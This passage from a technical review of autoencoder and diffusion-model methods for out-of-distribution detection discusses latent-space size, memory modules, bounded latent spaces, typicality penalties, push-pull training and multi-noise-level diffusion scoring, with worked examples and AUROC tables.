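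A linear autoencoder with a one-number code reconstructed both ID points and outliers poorly, with mean errors of 1.386 and 1.435 respectively. Its AUROC was 0.422. The example with the axes shows how a model with too little capacity can score below chance. One line cannot cover both axes, and if the data vary equally along both, the diagonal y = x fits the data as well as any other line. A model that uses this diagonal reconstructs the familiar point (1, 0, 0) as (0.5, 0.5, 0), with an error of 0.71, but reconstructs the outlier (1, 1, 0) exactly.

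### When the latent space is too small

When the components do have directions in common, a model that lacks capacity tends to keep those and discard what is specific to each component. Yamaç and colleagues prove this for a linear autoencoder under simplifying conditions: M equally common components, each centred on zero, whose specific directions are at right angles to one another. A shared direction varies in all the data, so its variance σ_W² counts in full. A direction specific to one component varies in only a fraction 1/M of the data, so its variance σ_C² counts as σ_C²/M. The autoencoder keeps the directions with the most variance in the pooled data, and therefore keeps the shared ones first whenever

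σ_W² > σ_C²/M

Suppose the shared variance is 1 and the specific variance is 3. With two components, the variance along each specific direction, averaged over the components, is 1.5, so the autoencoder keeps those directions first. With ten components, that average falls to 0.3 and the autoencoder keeps the shared direction first. More varied ID data can therefore lead a model of fixed size to favour what the components share over the differences it needs to reproduce each one. For nonlinear networks, this argument relies on a local approximation and does not prove what training will produce.

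On the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7, an autoencoder with the same design as the Bouman-Heskes baseline but a code of nine numbers instead of two raised the AUROC from 0.866 to 0.893. The F1 score, which combines the share of outliers caught with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 0.693 to 0.780 at a threshold set by the 95th percentile of ID scores. The larger model's AUROC varied by only about 0.008 between random seeds, so the improvement is unlikely to be noise. A smaller latent space is thus not always better, although comparing two sizes cannot show which size is best. Yamaç and colleagues attribute the gain to the larger code's room for directions specific to each digit, which a two-number code may merge.

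The larger code did not remove the opposite failure. In a two-stage version of the model, a second autoencoder works on the codes that the first one produces, so an input can be flagged either by its image reconstruction error or by how much the second stage changes its code. Image error flagged 88% of the 8s but only 12% of the 1s. The change in the code flagged 58% of the 1s, so the first stage had often preserved whatever made them unfamiliar. Yamaç and colleagues conclude that 1s tend to lie in the join of 4, 5 and 7 but outside their union.

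The 9s were even harder to detect, because 87% of them triggered neither signal. Yamaç and colleagues attribute this to pixel distance, since a 9 can be close to the union itself when measured that way. If they are right, many 9s would have a small error even with an ideal learned range, so no choice of latent size would solve the problem.

### Blurred images with smaller errors than sharp ones

Yamaç and colleagues found both failures on the same images when they compared reconstructions of 200 sharp video frames from the REDS dataset with reconstructions of the same frames at five levels of motion blur. They measured quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels (dB). Each extra 10 dB corresponds to a tenfold drop in mean squared error.

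A VAE reconstructed the sharp frames with a PSNR of 27.59 dB and the most strongly blurred ones with a PSNR of 37.01 dB. The 9.42 dB difference means that the squared error was roughly nine times as large on the sharp frames, even though these were the familiar ones. PSNR rose with every increase in blur, while AUROC fell from 0.355 at the mildest level to 0.035 at the strongest. AUROC was below 0.5 at every level, so the detector usually scored blurred frames as more familiar than sharp ones, and did so more often as the blur increased.

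This VAE reproduces fine detail badly, so blurring a frame, which removes fine detail, lowers its reconstruction error. Noise raises the error. When Yamaç and colleagues added Gaussian noise to 24 other photographs, the same VAE's error distinguished the noisy versions from the clean originals with an AUROC of 0.998. The error seems to depend largely on how much fine detail an image contains, whether that detail is part of the original image or added noise.

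A plain autoencoder reconstructed the sharp frames at 63.04 dB and the most blurred ones at 62.72 dB. Both reconstructions were so accurate that the error was nearly useless for telling sharp frames from blurred ones (AUROC 0.572). The code contained three numbers for every four in the image, so the autoencoder had to discard little information.

Yamaç and colleagues attribute the VAE's behaviour to the probabilistic penalty on its latent space, which reduces fidelity and can favour coarse content. Their comparison doesn't isolate that cause. They took the VAE from the image generator Stable Diffusion and did not train it on their own clean photographs. It had about 100 times as many parameters as the plain autoencoder, and its code held about one number for every 48 in the image. A code this small might lose fine detail even without the penalty.

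A network with the same architecture and code size as the plain autoencoder did much better after push–pull training, which penalises it for reproducing artificially degraded images. It reconstructed sharp frames at 43.42 dB and the most blurred ones at 30.51 dB, with an AUROC of 0.9985. The training images included synthetic blur, so blur in general was not new to the network. Even so, the result shows that a model with a large code can reconstruct familiar images well and at least some others poorly.

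### How much information the code should hold

Cai and colleagues approach the trade-off through information theory. The entropy H(X) of a random image X is the average amount of information, in bits, needed to specify it. The mutual information I(X; Z) is the amount that the code Z reveals about the image. Writing Xₙ for normal images and Xₐ for abnormal ones, they require an ideal autoencoder to satisfy two equations:

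I(Xₙ; Z) = H(Xₙ)

I(Xₐ; Z) = H(Xₙ)

Together, the equations describe the ideal code mentioned earlier, which holds everything about the healthy image and nothing about the lesion. Ordinary training enforces only the equation for normal images, so Cai and colleagues propose reducing the entropy of the latent space until it matches that of the normal data.

Suppose, for example, that there are eight equally likely healthy images, so specifying one takes 3 bits, and that a lesion can appear in any of four places, which takes another 2 bits. A 5-bit code has 32 possible values. The healthy images need only eight of them, and training does not constrain the other 24, so some may decode to images with lesions. With a 3-bit code, the healthy images use all eight values, so a diseased scan must share its code with a healthy image and is reconstructed as that image. A 2-bit code has only four values,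 so at least four of the eight healthy images are reconstructed incorrectly.

At 3 bits, the learned range is exactly the set of healthy images, which is the union in the geometry of Yamaç and colleagues. A diseased scan may be reconstructed as some other healthy image rather than the healthy version of itself, but its error will be positive either way.

Real latent spaces are harder to control because they hold continuous numbers, and a single real number can in principle carry unlimited information. The number of latent dimensions is therefore only a rough stand-in for entropy. Cai and colleagues use it anyway because it is easy to change. They trained the same autoencoder with eight latent sizes on two sets of chest X-rays (RSNA and VinDr-CXR) and two sets of brain scans (Brain Tumor and BraTS2021), and obtained these AUROC values:

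| Latent size | RSNA | VinDr-CXR | Brain Tumor | BraTS2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.594 | 0.366 | 0.728 |
| 2 | 0.675 | 0.605 | 0.473 | 0.772 |
| 4 | **0.729** | **0.613** | 0.708 | 0.794 |
| 8 | 0.694 | 0.574 | 0.841 | 0.810 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.859 | **0.826** |
| 32 | 0.628 | 0.525 | **0.871** | 0.821 |
| 64 | 0.607 | 0.490 | 0.868 | 0.813 |
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.486 | 0.865 | 0.805 |

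In each column, accuracy rises to a peak and then falls, as we would expect if a code can be too small or too large. How much accuracy is lost in each case differs greatly between datasets. On Brain Tumor, accuracy with a code of 128 numbers is only 0.006 below the best result, while a code of one number inverts the score, so accuracy falls below chance. On VinDr-CXR, the large codes fall below chance instead.

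Cai and colleagues attribute the larger codes for brain scans to the greater variety of healthy scans, which differ between people and between slices through the same head. Features of the datasets could also explain the larger codes. According to *MedIAnomaly*, some of the tumour-free images in the Brain Tumor dataset come from a collection that supplied no tumour images, and some of the tumour images come from one that supplied no healthy images. A detector may therefore respond partly to the source of a scan. In BraTS2021, tumours are more common in the central slices, which also contain more detail, so *MedIAnomaly* gives scores for whole images only for reference.

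The results also fit the theory less closely than the peaks suggest. On RSNA, Cai and colleagues found that reconstruction errors kept falling until the code had about 512 numbers. A code of four numbers therefore cannot contain all the information about a healthy X-ray, which the equation for normal images requires, yet it gave the best detection. The code may need to hold only the information that helps separate healthy images from diseased ones, a weaker condition than the one they derive.

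Even with a code of more than 512 numbers, the autoencoder's errors were smallest on the training images, larger on new healthy images and largest on diseased ones, so it had not become a perfect copier. This lends some support to *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?* (2022), which objects that most researchers justify the bottleneck by analogy and never test an autoencoder without one. It proposes a Bayesian autoencoder with an enlarged latent space or with skip connections, which carry information around the bottleneck, on the reasoning that such a model estimates the density of the data and may benefit from being more expressive. The results from Cai and colleagues suggest that the need for a bottleneck depends on the data, since a large code did little harm on Brain Tumor but a great deal on the chest X-rays.

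### Why familiar data cannot settle the size

Engineers normally choose settings such as latent size by testing them on held-out data. Here the held-out data are all ID, and their reconstruction error is a poor guide to detection performance. On RSNA, choosing by this error would mean using a code of hundreds of numbers, although a code of four gave the best detection. In the toy experiment, it would mean choosing the linear model (AUROC 0.456) over the nonlinear one (AUROC 1.000).

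More ID data would not help, because ID data can show only whether the learned range includes those data, not what else it includes. In the example of the two axes, a model whose range is the union of the axes and a model whose range is the whole plane both have zero error on every ID point. No test on ID points can distinguish them, even though only the first model detects (1, 1, 0) as out-of-distribution.

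The best size also depends on which outliers occur. If they all resembled (0, 0, 1), a range as large as the join would detect every one, and a more compact range would bring no benefit. On BraTS2021, the best size depended on the task. A code of 16 numbers was best for deciding whether a slice contained a tumour, whereas a code of eight had the highest average precision for marking the tumour's pixels, although those results varied widely between runs.

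Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they found the best code sizes from evaluation results, which an engineer without diseased scans could not do. They hope to estimate the entropy of the normal data directly instead. Their comparison with other methods favours their own because they tuned only its code size. They report that a plain autoencoder of the best size beats three more elaborate models on all four datasets, but they left those models at the default code size of 16 numbers. On RSNA, the tuned autoencoder reached 0.729, against 0.696 for an autoencoder with a memory of normal patterns. With a 16-number code, the plain autoencoder reached only 0.675.

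*MedIAnomaly* has no validation set for choosing between models, because abnormal images are unavailable during training, and its autoencoders use a 16-number code by default. In the sweep by Cai and colleagues, that size scored best on BraTS2021 and only 0.012 below the best size on Brain Tumor, but about 0.05 below the best on both sets of chest X-rays. For their standard benchmarks, by contrast, Yamaç and colleagues choose among saved versions of each model with a validation set that includes anomalies. They train only on ID data, but the reported accuracy assumes that some anomalies are available for choosing a model.

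## Keeping the latent space compact: memory, density and training penalties

An engineer with only ID data cannot tell how many latent dimensions are right, so many detectors restrict the latent space in other ways. How well a restriction works depends largely on where the codes of OOD inputs fall. Zhou noted that an OOD input should have a large reconstruction error if its code lies among the training codes, but the decoder may reproduce it accurately if the code lies elsewhere. Some methods therefore force every code into the region the training codes occupy, while others leave the codes where they are and add a penalty for being far from that region. Changing the training loss can also make the model reproduce fewer unfamiliar inputs.

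### Rebuilding inputs from stored codes

Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, put a memory between the encoder and the decoder. The memory is a table of N vectors, m₁ to m_N, each as long as the code. The encoder's output z no longer reaches the decoder and serves only to look up entries. The decoder receives a weighted average of them:

ẑ = w₁m₁ + … + w_N m_N

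The weights are positive, add up to 1 and depend on the cosine similarity between z and each entry, which measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction:

wᵢ = exp(cos(z, mᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(cos(z, mⱼ))

Training adjusts the memory entries together with the encoder and decoder, and the entries stay fixed afterwards. Because the training data are all familiar, the entries come to hold codes typical of familiar inputs. When Gong and colleagues trained on images of the digit 9 and decoded single entries, they got blurry, noisy 9s.

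The memory prevents extrapolation in the latent space because the decoder receives a weighted average of its entries, which cannot lie outside the region they enclose. Suppose the memory holds (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an input has the code (100, 100). Both entries are equally similar to this code, so the decoder receives (0.5, 0.5) and the code's large magnitude is lost.

Interpolation is harder to prevent, because (0.5, 0.5) is a mixture that may not correspond to any familiar input. The formula also makes mixing unavoidable. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so no weight can be more than e², or about 7.4, times any other. With the 100 entries that Gong and colleagues used for MNIST, even a perfect match gets at most 7% of the total weight. Because a mixture of many entries could reproduce some anomalies, they set every weight below a threshold to zero and rescale the rest. They recommend a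 threshold between 1/N and 3/N. The average weight is always 1/N, so even the lowest setting discards every entry with no more than average weight. An extra loss term also encourages the model to use few entries.

With these changes, a model trained on 5s and given a 9 returned a 5 shaped roughly like that 9. In one-class tests, where one class at a time is ID and the others are OOD, the memory raised average AUROC from 0.962 to 0.975 on MNIST and from 0.571 to 0.609 on CIFAR-10. Most of the gain came from the memory, since the version without the sparsity measures reached 0.973 and 0.606. Sparsity mattered more on ShanghaiTech, a set of surveillance videos, where adding a memory without the sparsity measures lowered AUROC from 0.697 to 0.688, while adding one with them raised it to 0.712.

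Gong and colleagues report detection scores but not reconstruction errors on normal data, so it is unclear how much the memory increases those errors. It probably increases them somewhat, because it also replaces the codes of ID inputs, and rare but legitimate inputs will match the entries least well. For video, each entry describes a small region rather than a whole clip. This lets the decoder combine familiar regions in unfamiliar arrangements, so an anomaly made of ordinary parts may still have a low error.

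### Filling a bounded space with familiar images

Perera et al. (2019) designed *OCGAN* so that every code in a bounded space would decode to a familiar image. A tanh function at the end of the encoder keeps each number in the code between −1 and 1, so all codes lie in a cube. The method also uses two discriminators, the networks that a GAN trains to tell real examples from generated ones. One compares the codes of ID images with uniformly random points in the cube, which pushes the encoder to spread those codes throughout it. The other compares real images with images decoded from random points, which pushes the decoder to produce a plausible ID image from any point in the cube.

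Random points can miss small bad patches, such as the one that decoded to Bouman's false digit. OCGAN therefore trains a classifier to recognise poor images, uses gradient descent to search the cube for codes that produce them, and then trains the model on those codes. The survey *One-Class Classification* (2021) concludes that after training converges, every code is guaranteed to give an image of the ID class. This is true only if the adversarial training succeeds completely, and a gradient search cannot prove that no bad patch remains.

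Park, Jung and Teoh (2020), in *Discriminative Multi-level Reconstruction under Compact Latent Space for One-Class Novelty Detection*, argue that bounding the latent space with tanh can also worsen reconstructions of familiar images by squeezing the codes of different images together. They keep a 100-dimensional cube but remove the tanh, so only the discriminator encourages codes to stay inside it. OOD inputs could then have codes outside the cube, but Park and colleagues expect them to fall inside because deep encoders often fail to distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Their plots show OOD codes within the same bounds.

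In this design, it is an advantage for OOD inputs to land among ID codes. The decoder should turn a horse into an aeroplane if it has learned only aeroplanes, and the detector then has to notice the difference. Pixel error turned out to be poor at this. Park and colleagues also measured the error in the last hidden layer of the image discriminator, written f_L:

S(x) = ‖f_L(x) − f_L(x̂)‖₁

where the subscript means the sum of absolute differences. Another version of the score uses the angle between the two feature vectors after subtracting each vector's mean. On the one-class CIFAR-10 test, the same trained model had an average AUROC of 0.635 with pixel error, 0.712 with the feature distance and 0.741 with the angle.

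Park and colleagues' ablation suggests that the choice of score mattered more than the shape of the latent space. With pixel error, all four variants of the model scored between 0.632 and 0.647, including one with tanh and none of the new losses. The variants differed clearly only when they were scored by comparing features, with the angle score ranging from 0.680 for the tanh variant to 0.741 for the full model.

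One of their losses trains the encoder to recover the code of each generated image. This helps if the generated images resemble ID data, but otherwise it teaches the autoencoder to reproduce OOD images. On MNIST, Park and colleagues found that the generator generalised too well, and they cut the weight of this loss from 1 to 0.001.

### Measuring how unusual the code is

A simpler option leaves the trained autoencoder alone and scores the code as well as the error. In 2018, Denouden and colleagues proposed combining the reconstruction error with the Mahalanobis distance of the code. If the training codes have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the numbers in the code vary separately and together, this distance is

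D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

When a code is a single number, D is how many standard deviations it lies from the mean. The small ReLU network described earlier gives its training points codes between 0 and 1. If these codes are evenly spread, their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.29. The point (100, 100), which the network reconstructs perfectly, has a code of 100, about 345 standard deviations from the mean, so the detector can flag it. The model has not changed, so it reconstructs ID inputs as well as before.

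The distance does not help with codes in the gap between two clusters. Suppose half of the training codes lie around −5 and half around 5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The overall mean is 0, so a code of 0, in the middle of the gap, has a distance of zero. A typical training code at 5 has a distance of about 1 and looks more suspicious. A density with several peaks would avoid this problem, but the engineer would have to choose the number of peaks. No latent distance can flag an OOD input whose code lies inside a cluster, so the detector still depends on the reconstruction error for such inputs.

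### A typicality penalty in an invertible network

Osada and colleagues combine the two signals in a normalizing flow, an invertible network such as Glow. The network f maps an image x to a code z with as many numbers as the image has, and f⁻¹ maps the code back. There is no bottleneck, so with exact arithmetic the flow would reconstruct every possible input perfectly. Computers round numbers, however, and the rounding leaves a small reconstruction error. Osada and colleagues start from a known bound on it:

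‖x − f⁻¹(f(x))‖ ≤ Lip(f⁻¹) · ‖δ_z‖ + ‖δ_x‖

Here δ_z is the numerical error in computing the code, and δ_x is the numerical error in mapping it back. Lip(f⁻¹) is the local Lipschitz constant of the inverse, which limits how much the inverse's output can change per unit of change in the code. A rounding error of 0.000001 in the code can change the image by at most 0.00001 if the constant is 10, but by up to 0.01 if it is 10,000.

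Osada and colleagues argue that the model's density changes abruptly just outside the surface on which the ID data lie, which requires a large Lipschitz constant there. An input slightly off the surface should therefore have a larger error than one on it. They also argue that inputs far from the surface have codes so improbable that the calculation loses precision. The bound supports only part of this argument, because it is an upper limit, and a large constant allows a large error but does not cause one. The argument also does not carry over directly to an ordinary autoencoder, where most of the error comes from information that the bottleneck discards.

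The typicality penalty increases the error for unusual codes. Typical codes in d dimensions have a length close to √d, so the method measures how far the length of z departs from that value:

ξ(z) = −sign(‖z‖ − √d) · ((‖z‖ − √d) / √d)²

It then moves the code by λξ(z) along its own direction before decoding it:

S(x) = ‖x − f⁻¹(z + λξ(z) · z/‖z‖)‖

For CIFAR-10, √d is 55.4, and Osada and colleagues set λ to 50. Adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool a classifier, had a median code length of 63.9 under one strong attack. The penalty moves a code of that length by about 1.2 units. It moves a code of length 56, which is close to the expected value, by only about 0.005, so it reduces accuracy on ID inputs very little.

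On CIFAR-10 against 11 kinds of OOD image, average AUROC was 0.949 for the flow's error alone and 0.963 with the penalty, compared with 0.662 for a plain autoencoder. The penalty mattered far more on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, where it raised the average from 0.799 to 0.974. Some individual results show why the combination helps:

| OOD images (TinyImageNet as ID) | Code length alone | Error alone | Error with penalty |
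|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA faces | 0.975 | 0.467 | 0.956 |
| Bedrooms | 0.988 | 0.620 | 0.990 |
| Carlini–Wagner adversarial images | 0.519 | 0.924 | 0.924 |

Reconstruction error alone detected faces slightly worse than chance, but their latent codes had unusual lengths. Images altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack had codes of ordinary length. Osada and colleagues split these codes into two parts for CIFAR-10 and found that deviations in one part cancelled those in the other, which kept the total length normal. The penalty for unusual length therefore had no effect on these images, but the flow's reconstruction error still detected them.

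Osada and colleagues acknowledge that the method would have difficulty detecting an OOD input that lies on the ID surface and has a typical code. They chose λ empirically, using 100 for TinyImageNet, and an engineer with no OOD examples would need another way to set it. Their 2022 tests also treat all of CIFAR-10 or TinyImageNet as ID, so the results measure something different from those of the one-class tests.

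### Raising the error on the model's own samples

In 2021, Yoon and colleagues introduced the normalized autoencoder, which applies to the reconstruction error the constraint that a density must integrate to one. It treats the error E(x) as an energy and defines the density

p(x) = exp(−E(x)/T) / Z

where T is a constant and Z is the number that makes the density integrate to one. Inputs with a low error have a high density. Training maximises the density of the ID data, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights is

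(average of ∇E over ID data − average of ∇E over samples from p) / T

Following this gradient downhill lowers the error on ID data and raises it on inputs that the model itself considers likely.

Suppose there are only three possible inputs, A, B and C, and only A is ID. The model reconstructs A and B perfectly and C with an error of 2. With T = 1, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. Ordinary training would stop here because the error on A is zero. The normalized autoencoder would keep training, and it would push up the error on B most strongly because B appears among its samples far more often than C. If the error on B also reaches 2, the probability of A rises to 0.79.

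The method thus looks for the OOD inputs that the model reconstructs best, which are the ones a detector is most likely to miss. Its weakness is that images can't be sampled directly from p, so training relies on approximate methods such as a chain of small random steps towards lower error. If the chain never reaches an isolated low-error region, the error there stays low. Sampling also slows training, and raising the error just outside the ID data can raise it on ID inputs too, because the same weights reconstruct both.

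### Push–pull training

In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç and colleagues choose the inputs to reject by altering ID examples. They add a perturbation to an ID input s, pass the result s̃ through the network and obtain a reconstruction ŝ. If d is a distance, the push–pull loss is

L = d(ŝ, s) + max(0, α · d(s̃, s) − d(ŝ, s̃))

The first term pulls the reconstruction towards the clean input. The second pushes it away from the perturbed input until the distance between them is at least α times the size of the perturbation. Training also keeps the usual reconstruction loss on clean inputs.

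In the example where the ID data lie on the x and y axes, let s be (1, 0, 0), s̃ be (1, 1, 0) and α be 1. A model that reproduces the whole plane returns (1, 1, 0), so the pull and push terms each add 1 to the push–pull loss. A model that reproduces only the axes can return (1, 0, 0), which gives a push–pull loss of 0. The ordinary loss is the same for both models.

The pull alone would favour the same answer. Without the push (α = 0), the method is a denoising autoencoder, which learns to restore clean inputs from altered ones. Yamaç and colleagues argue that the push helps because real data lie near the ideal surface but not exactly on it, so setting α above 1 can add a useful constraint. Their results on one-class CIFAR-10 fit this argument. Average AUROC was 0.690 for the plain autoencoder, 0.693 with the pull alone, 0.695 with α = 1 and 0.713 with α = 2, and it stopped improving beyond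 that. On one-class MNIST, however, most of the gain came from the pull alone, which raised the average from 0.947 to 0.985. The best setting with a push reached 0.994.

### Adding a nested stage

Yamaç and colleagues then repeat the procedure in the latent space. They freeze the trained autoencoder and train a second one on its codes with the push–pull loss. The final reconstruction passes through both decoders. Ideally, each stage removes part of the unwanted learned range and preserves the ID data. The table gives AUROC on MNIST with 4, 5 and 7 as the ID digits, averaged over five random seeds. Sparsity is an additional penalty on the model's representation, and masking hides parts of the training images.

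| Training | One stage | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| Denoising | 0.895 | 0.895 |
| Push–pull | 0.897 | 0.909 |
| Push–pull and masking | 0.902 | 0.913 |
| Push–pull and sparsity | 0.903 | 0.928 |
| Push–pull, masking and sparsity | 0.899 | 0.929 |

Push–pull alone adds 0.004, no more than the variation between seeds. A second stage adds nothing to plain reconstruction, because it can copy its input. Almost all of the rise from 0.893 to 0.929 therefore depends on using push–pull, the second stage and sparsity together.

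The best combination also changes with the data. With seven ID digits (0, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9), the second stage raised AUROC from 0.722 to 0.816, but adding sparsity reduced the two-stage result to 0.782. With 1, 2, 5, 7 and 8 as the ID digits, the second stage changed AUROC only from 0.921 to 0.922. Yamaç and colleagues explain that the second stage mostly helps to detect 1s, which are ID in this set. Without OOD examples, an engineer could not directly measure which combination works best.

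In all 16 push–pull configurations, the second stage also moved the codes of OOD digits closer to the centre of the nearest ID cluster, reducing the median distance by 2% to 21%. OOD inputs thus increasingly land among ID codes, as in the bounded latent space of Park and colleagues. This makes the reconstruction less like the input, but it should also make a latent distance such as Mahalanobis less informative when computed after the second stage, so the two remedies may work against each other.

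### Beyond the training perturbations

The theoretical guarantee for push–pull training covers only the neighbourhoods of the perturbations sampled during training. In the MNIST experiment, most 9s still went undetected by both stages.

The experiment that Yamaç and colleagues ran on degraded photographs is a better test of how far the effect reaches. The training perturbations were blur, sensor noise, resizing and JPEG compression, so the model never saw rain or underwater images during training. Average AUROC was nevertheless much higher than for a plain autoencoder:

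| Degradation | Plain autoencoder | Push–pull | Push–pull, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.440 | 0.946 | 0.958 |
| Underwater | 0.295 | 0.967 | 0.985 |
| Mildest motion blur | 0.727 | 0.608 | 0.600 |
| Medium motion blur | 0.673 | 0.921 | 0.955 |

The benefit therefore extended well beyond the perturbations used in training. Other differences between the image collections could explain part of the rain and underwater results, because Yamaç and colleagues used photographs from a separate dataset as the ID examples whenever a degraded image had no clean original. Push–pull made the most mildly blurred frames harder to detect, even though training included blur.

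This experiment also shows most clearly how much a remedy can worsen the reconstruction of familiar images. On the sharp video frames, push–pull lowered the PSNR by about 20 dB compared with the plain autoencoder, and the second stage lowered it slightly further. The squared error on familiar images therefore became roughly 90 to 100 times as large. Detection could still improve because the plain autoencoder had been so accurate and the error on most degraded images rose even more.

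### One-class CIFAR-10 from 2019 to 2026

Several of these methods have results on the one-class CIFAR-10 test, averaged over the ten choices of ID class.

| Method | Year | Plain autoencoder in the same study | AUROC with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (Gong and colleagues) | 2019 | 0.571 | 0.609 |
| Bounded latent space (Perera and Nallapati) | 2019 | – | 0.657 |
| Bounded latent space, pixel error (Park and colleagues) | 2020 | – | 0.635 |
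| Bounded latent space, feature angle (Park and colleagues) | 2020 | – | 0.741 |
| Push–pull (Yamaç and colleagues) | 2026 | 0.690 | 0.713 |
| Push–pull, two stages (Yamaç and colleagues) | 2026 | 0.690 | 0.717 |

The plain autoencoder's score rose by 0.119 between the 2019 and 2026 studies, about three times the gain from adding a memory and over four times the gain from push–pull and nesting. The plain autoencoder in the 2026 study even scored higher than the 2019 memory model. The two studies used different architectures, and Yamaç and colleagues also normalised the contrast of every image, which may have reduced the advantage of faint images. They used anomalies to help choose among saved versions of each model, whereas Gong and colleagues set aside only normal data for validation. The comparison cannot separate these causes, but it shows that a remedy's score means little without a plain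 autoencoder trained and selected in the same way.

The highest figure in the table comes from the 2020 model of Park and colleagues. Yamaç and colleagues omit that model from their own table, where they compare their 0.717 with 0.696 for the best earlier method. When both models use pixel error, the 2026 method scores 0.717 and the 2020 model 0.635, so the older model's higher figure comes from comparing features.

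On CIFAR-100, with each of 20 broad categories as the ID class in turn, the two-stage method averaged 0.689. Two older methods, one that trains a network to recognise image transformations and one that trains it to restore erased attributes, scored 0.787 and 0.788. Yamaç and colleagues attribute their method's lower results on several of these categories to using reconstruction error as the score.

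## Adding noise and removing it: diffusion models as detectors

In a diffusion model, the bottleneck is the noise added to the input. The noise destroys part of the input, and the model replaces what is missing with whatever its training data make likely. More noise makes the bottleneck narrower, so a single trained model can reconstruct the same input through bottlenecks of different widths.

### Noise as an adjustable bottleneck

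Suppose the ID data are points in a plane, centred on the origin, with a variance of 1 along the x axis and only 0.01 along the y axis. The point (1, 0) is then ordinary, while (0, 1) lies ten standard deviations out. Along a direction with variance s², the denoiser with the lowest squared error on ID data returns, on average over the noise, this fraction of an input's coordinate:

ᾱₜs² / (ᾱₜs² + 1 − ᾱₜ)

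Here ᾱₜ comes from the noising equation and falls as the noise increases.

| Noise | ᾱₜ | ID input (1, 0) returns as | OOD input (0, 1) returns as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very little | 0.9999 | (1.00, 0) | (0, 0.99) |
| Moderate | 0.9 | (0.90, 0) | (0, 0.08) |
| Very heavy | 0.01 | (0.01, 0) | (0, 0.00) |

The detector works at intermediate noise levels, where the denoiser keeps most of the familiar point but removes the unfamiliar one because a large y value is far more likely to be noise than data. Both errors are close to zero when there is very little noise, because the denoiser keeps both points, and close to 1 when the noise is very heavy, because it removes both.

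Images behave in much the same way. In the diffusion model that Graham and colleagues trained, the variance of the noise added at each step rises linearly from 0.0015 to 0.0195 over 1,000 steps. A noised image at step 100 is the original with its pixel values scaled to 89%, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.46. By step 400 the pixel values are scaled to 36% and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.93, and by step 700 the pixel values are scaled to 6%. When the model was trained on house numbers, its reconstructions of other images began to look wrong after step 100 and barely resembled the input by step 400. Reconstructions of house numbers still resembled the input up to about step 500 or 600. Above step 700, the outputs looked more like new samples than reconstructions, whatever the input.

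*Projection Regret* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes the same range of behaviour in a model trained on CIFAR-10. With very little noise, the model left images unchanged, and with too much it produced entirely new ones. At a suitable level in between, it changed the object in an unfamiliar photograph but largely kept the background.

An earlier detector, *AnoDDPM* (Wyatt et al., 2022), relied on partial noising. Wyatt et al. used it to locate tumours in brain scans and found that they could detect anomalies without fully noising an image. Ordinary Gaussian noise missed larger anomalies, so they replaced it with simplex noise, which forms patches of adjustable size. But AnoDDPM reconstructs from a single noise level, which the engineer has to choose for each dataset. *Exploring Out-of-distribution Detection for Sparse-view Computed Tomography with Diffusion Models* (2024) likewise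 reports that the starting level strongly affects detection. With an adjustable bottleneck, the engineer still has to choose its size, but trying many sizes takes much less computation.

### One hundred reconstructions, one score

Graham and colleagues avoid the choice by using many noise levels and combining the results. Their detector, known as DDPM-OOD after the denoising diffusion probabilistic model it uses, scores an input in five steps:

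1. Take 100 noise levels, evenly spaced from step 10 to step 1,000.
2. Add noise to the input up to each level, then run the diffusion model back from there to a clean image.
3. Compare each of the 100 reconstructions with the input in two ways, by mean squared error and by a perceptual distance called LPIPS.
4. Standardise each of the 200 measurements against the same measurement on held-out ID images.
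5. Average the 200 standardised values to get the OOD score.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) feeds both images to a pre-trained image network, here AlexNet, and measures the distance between the network's internal features. It agrees well with people's judgements of how similar two images look. For example, shifting an image of a striped shirt by one pixel can produce a large squared error but should change LPIPS much less.

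Standardising is necessary because errors grow with the noise. If e is a test input's error at a given noise level, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the errors on held-out ID images at that level, the standardised value is z = (e − μ)/σ. Suppose the ID errors have a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.002 at a low noise level, and a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10 at a high level. A test image with errors of 0.02 and 0.30 has a raw average of 0.16, close to the ID average of 0.155. Its standardised values are 5 and 0, which average to a score of 2.5, clearly above the ID average of 0.

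This example also shows a drawback of averaging: the high noise level carried no information about the image, and including it halved the score. Graham and colleagues average anyway because they can't know in advance which levels will be informative. They also tried two more elaborate ways to combine the measurements, a Gaussian mixture model and a one-class support vector machine, each of which learns what ID measurements look like. Both did worse than the plain average on almost every pair of datasets. Graham and colleagues suspect both overfitted to noisy measurements.

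### Results on small images and medical scans

The main tests used FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, CelebA (celebrity faces) and SVHN (house numbers) as ID datasets. The OOD images came from the other datasets or were ID images flipped vertically or horizontally, which gave 15 ID–OOD pairs. The colour images measured 32 × 32 pixels. Graham and colleagues trained every competing method themselves, including a plain autoencoder, the memory autoencoder of Gong and colleagues, and a version of AnoDDPM with Gaussian noise at a fixed level of 250. The strongest competitor was density-of-states estimation (DoSE), which checks whether several statistics from a Glow model, including the likelihood, are typical of ID data.

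| ID and OOD images | Autoencoder | Memory | DoSE | One noise level | 100 noise levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | 0.750 | 0.569 | 0.981 | 0.918 | 0.974 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.032 | 0.042 | 0.964 | 0.378 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.753 | 0.694 | 0.546 | 0.602 | 0.685 |
| CelebA, CIFAR-10 | 0.421 | 0.515 | 0.849 | 0.802 | 0.990 |
| CelebA, SVHN | 0.027 | 0.058 | 0.994 | 0.673 | 1.000 |
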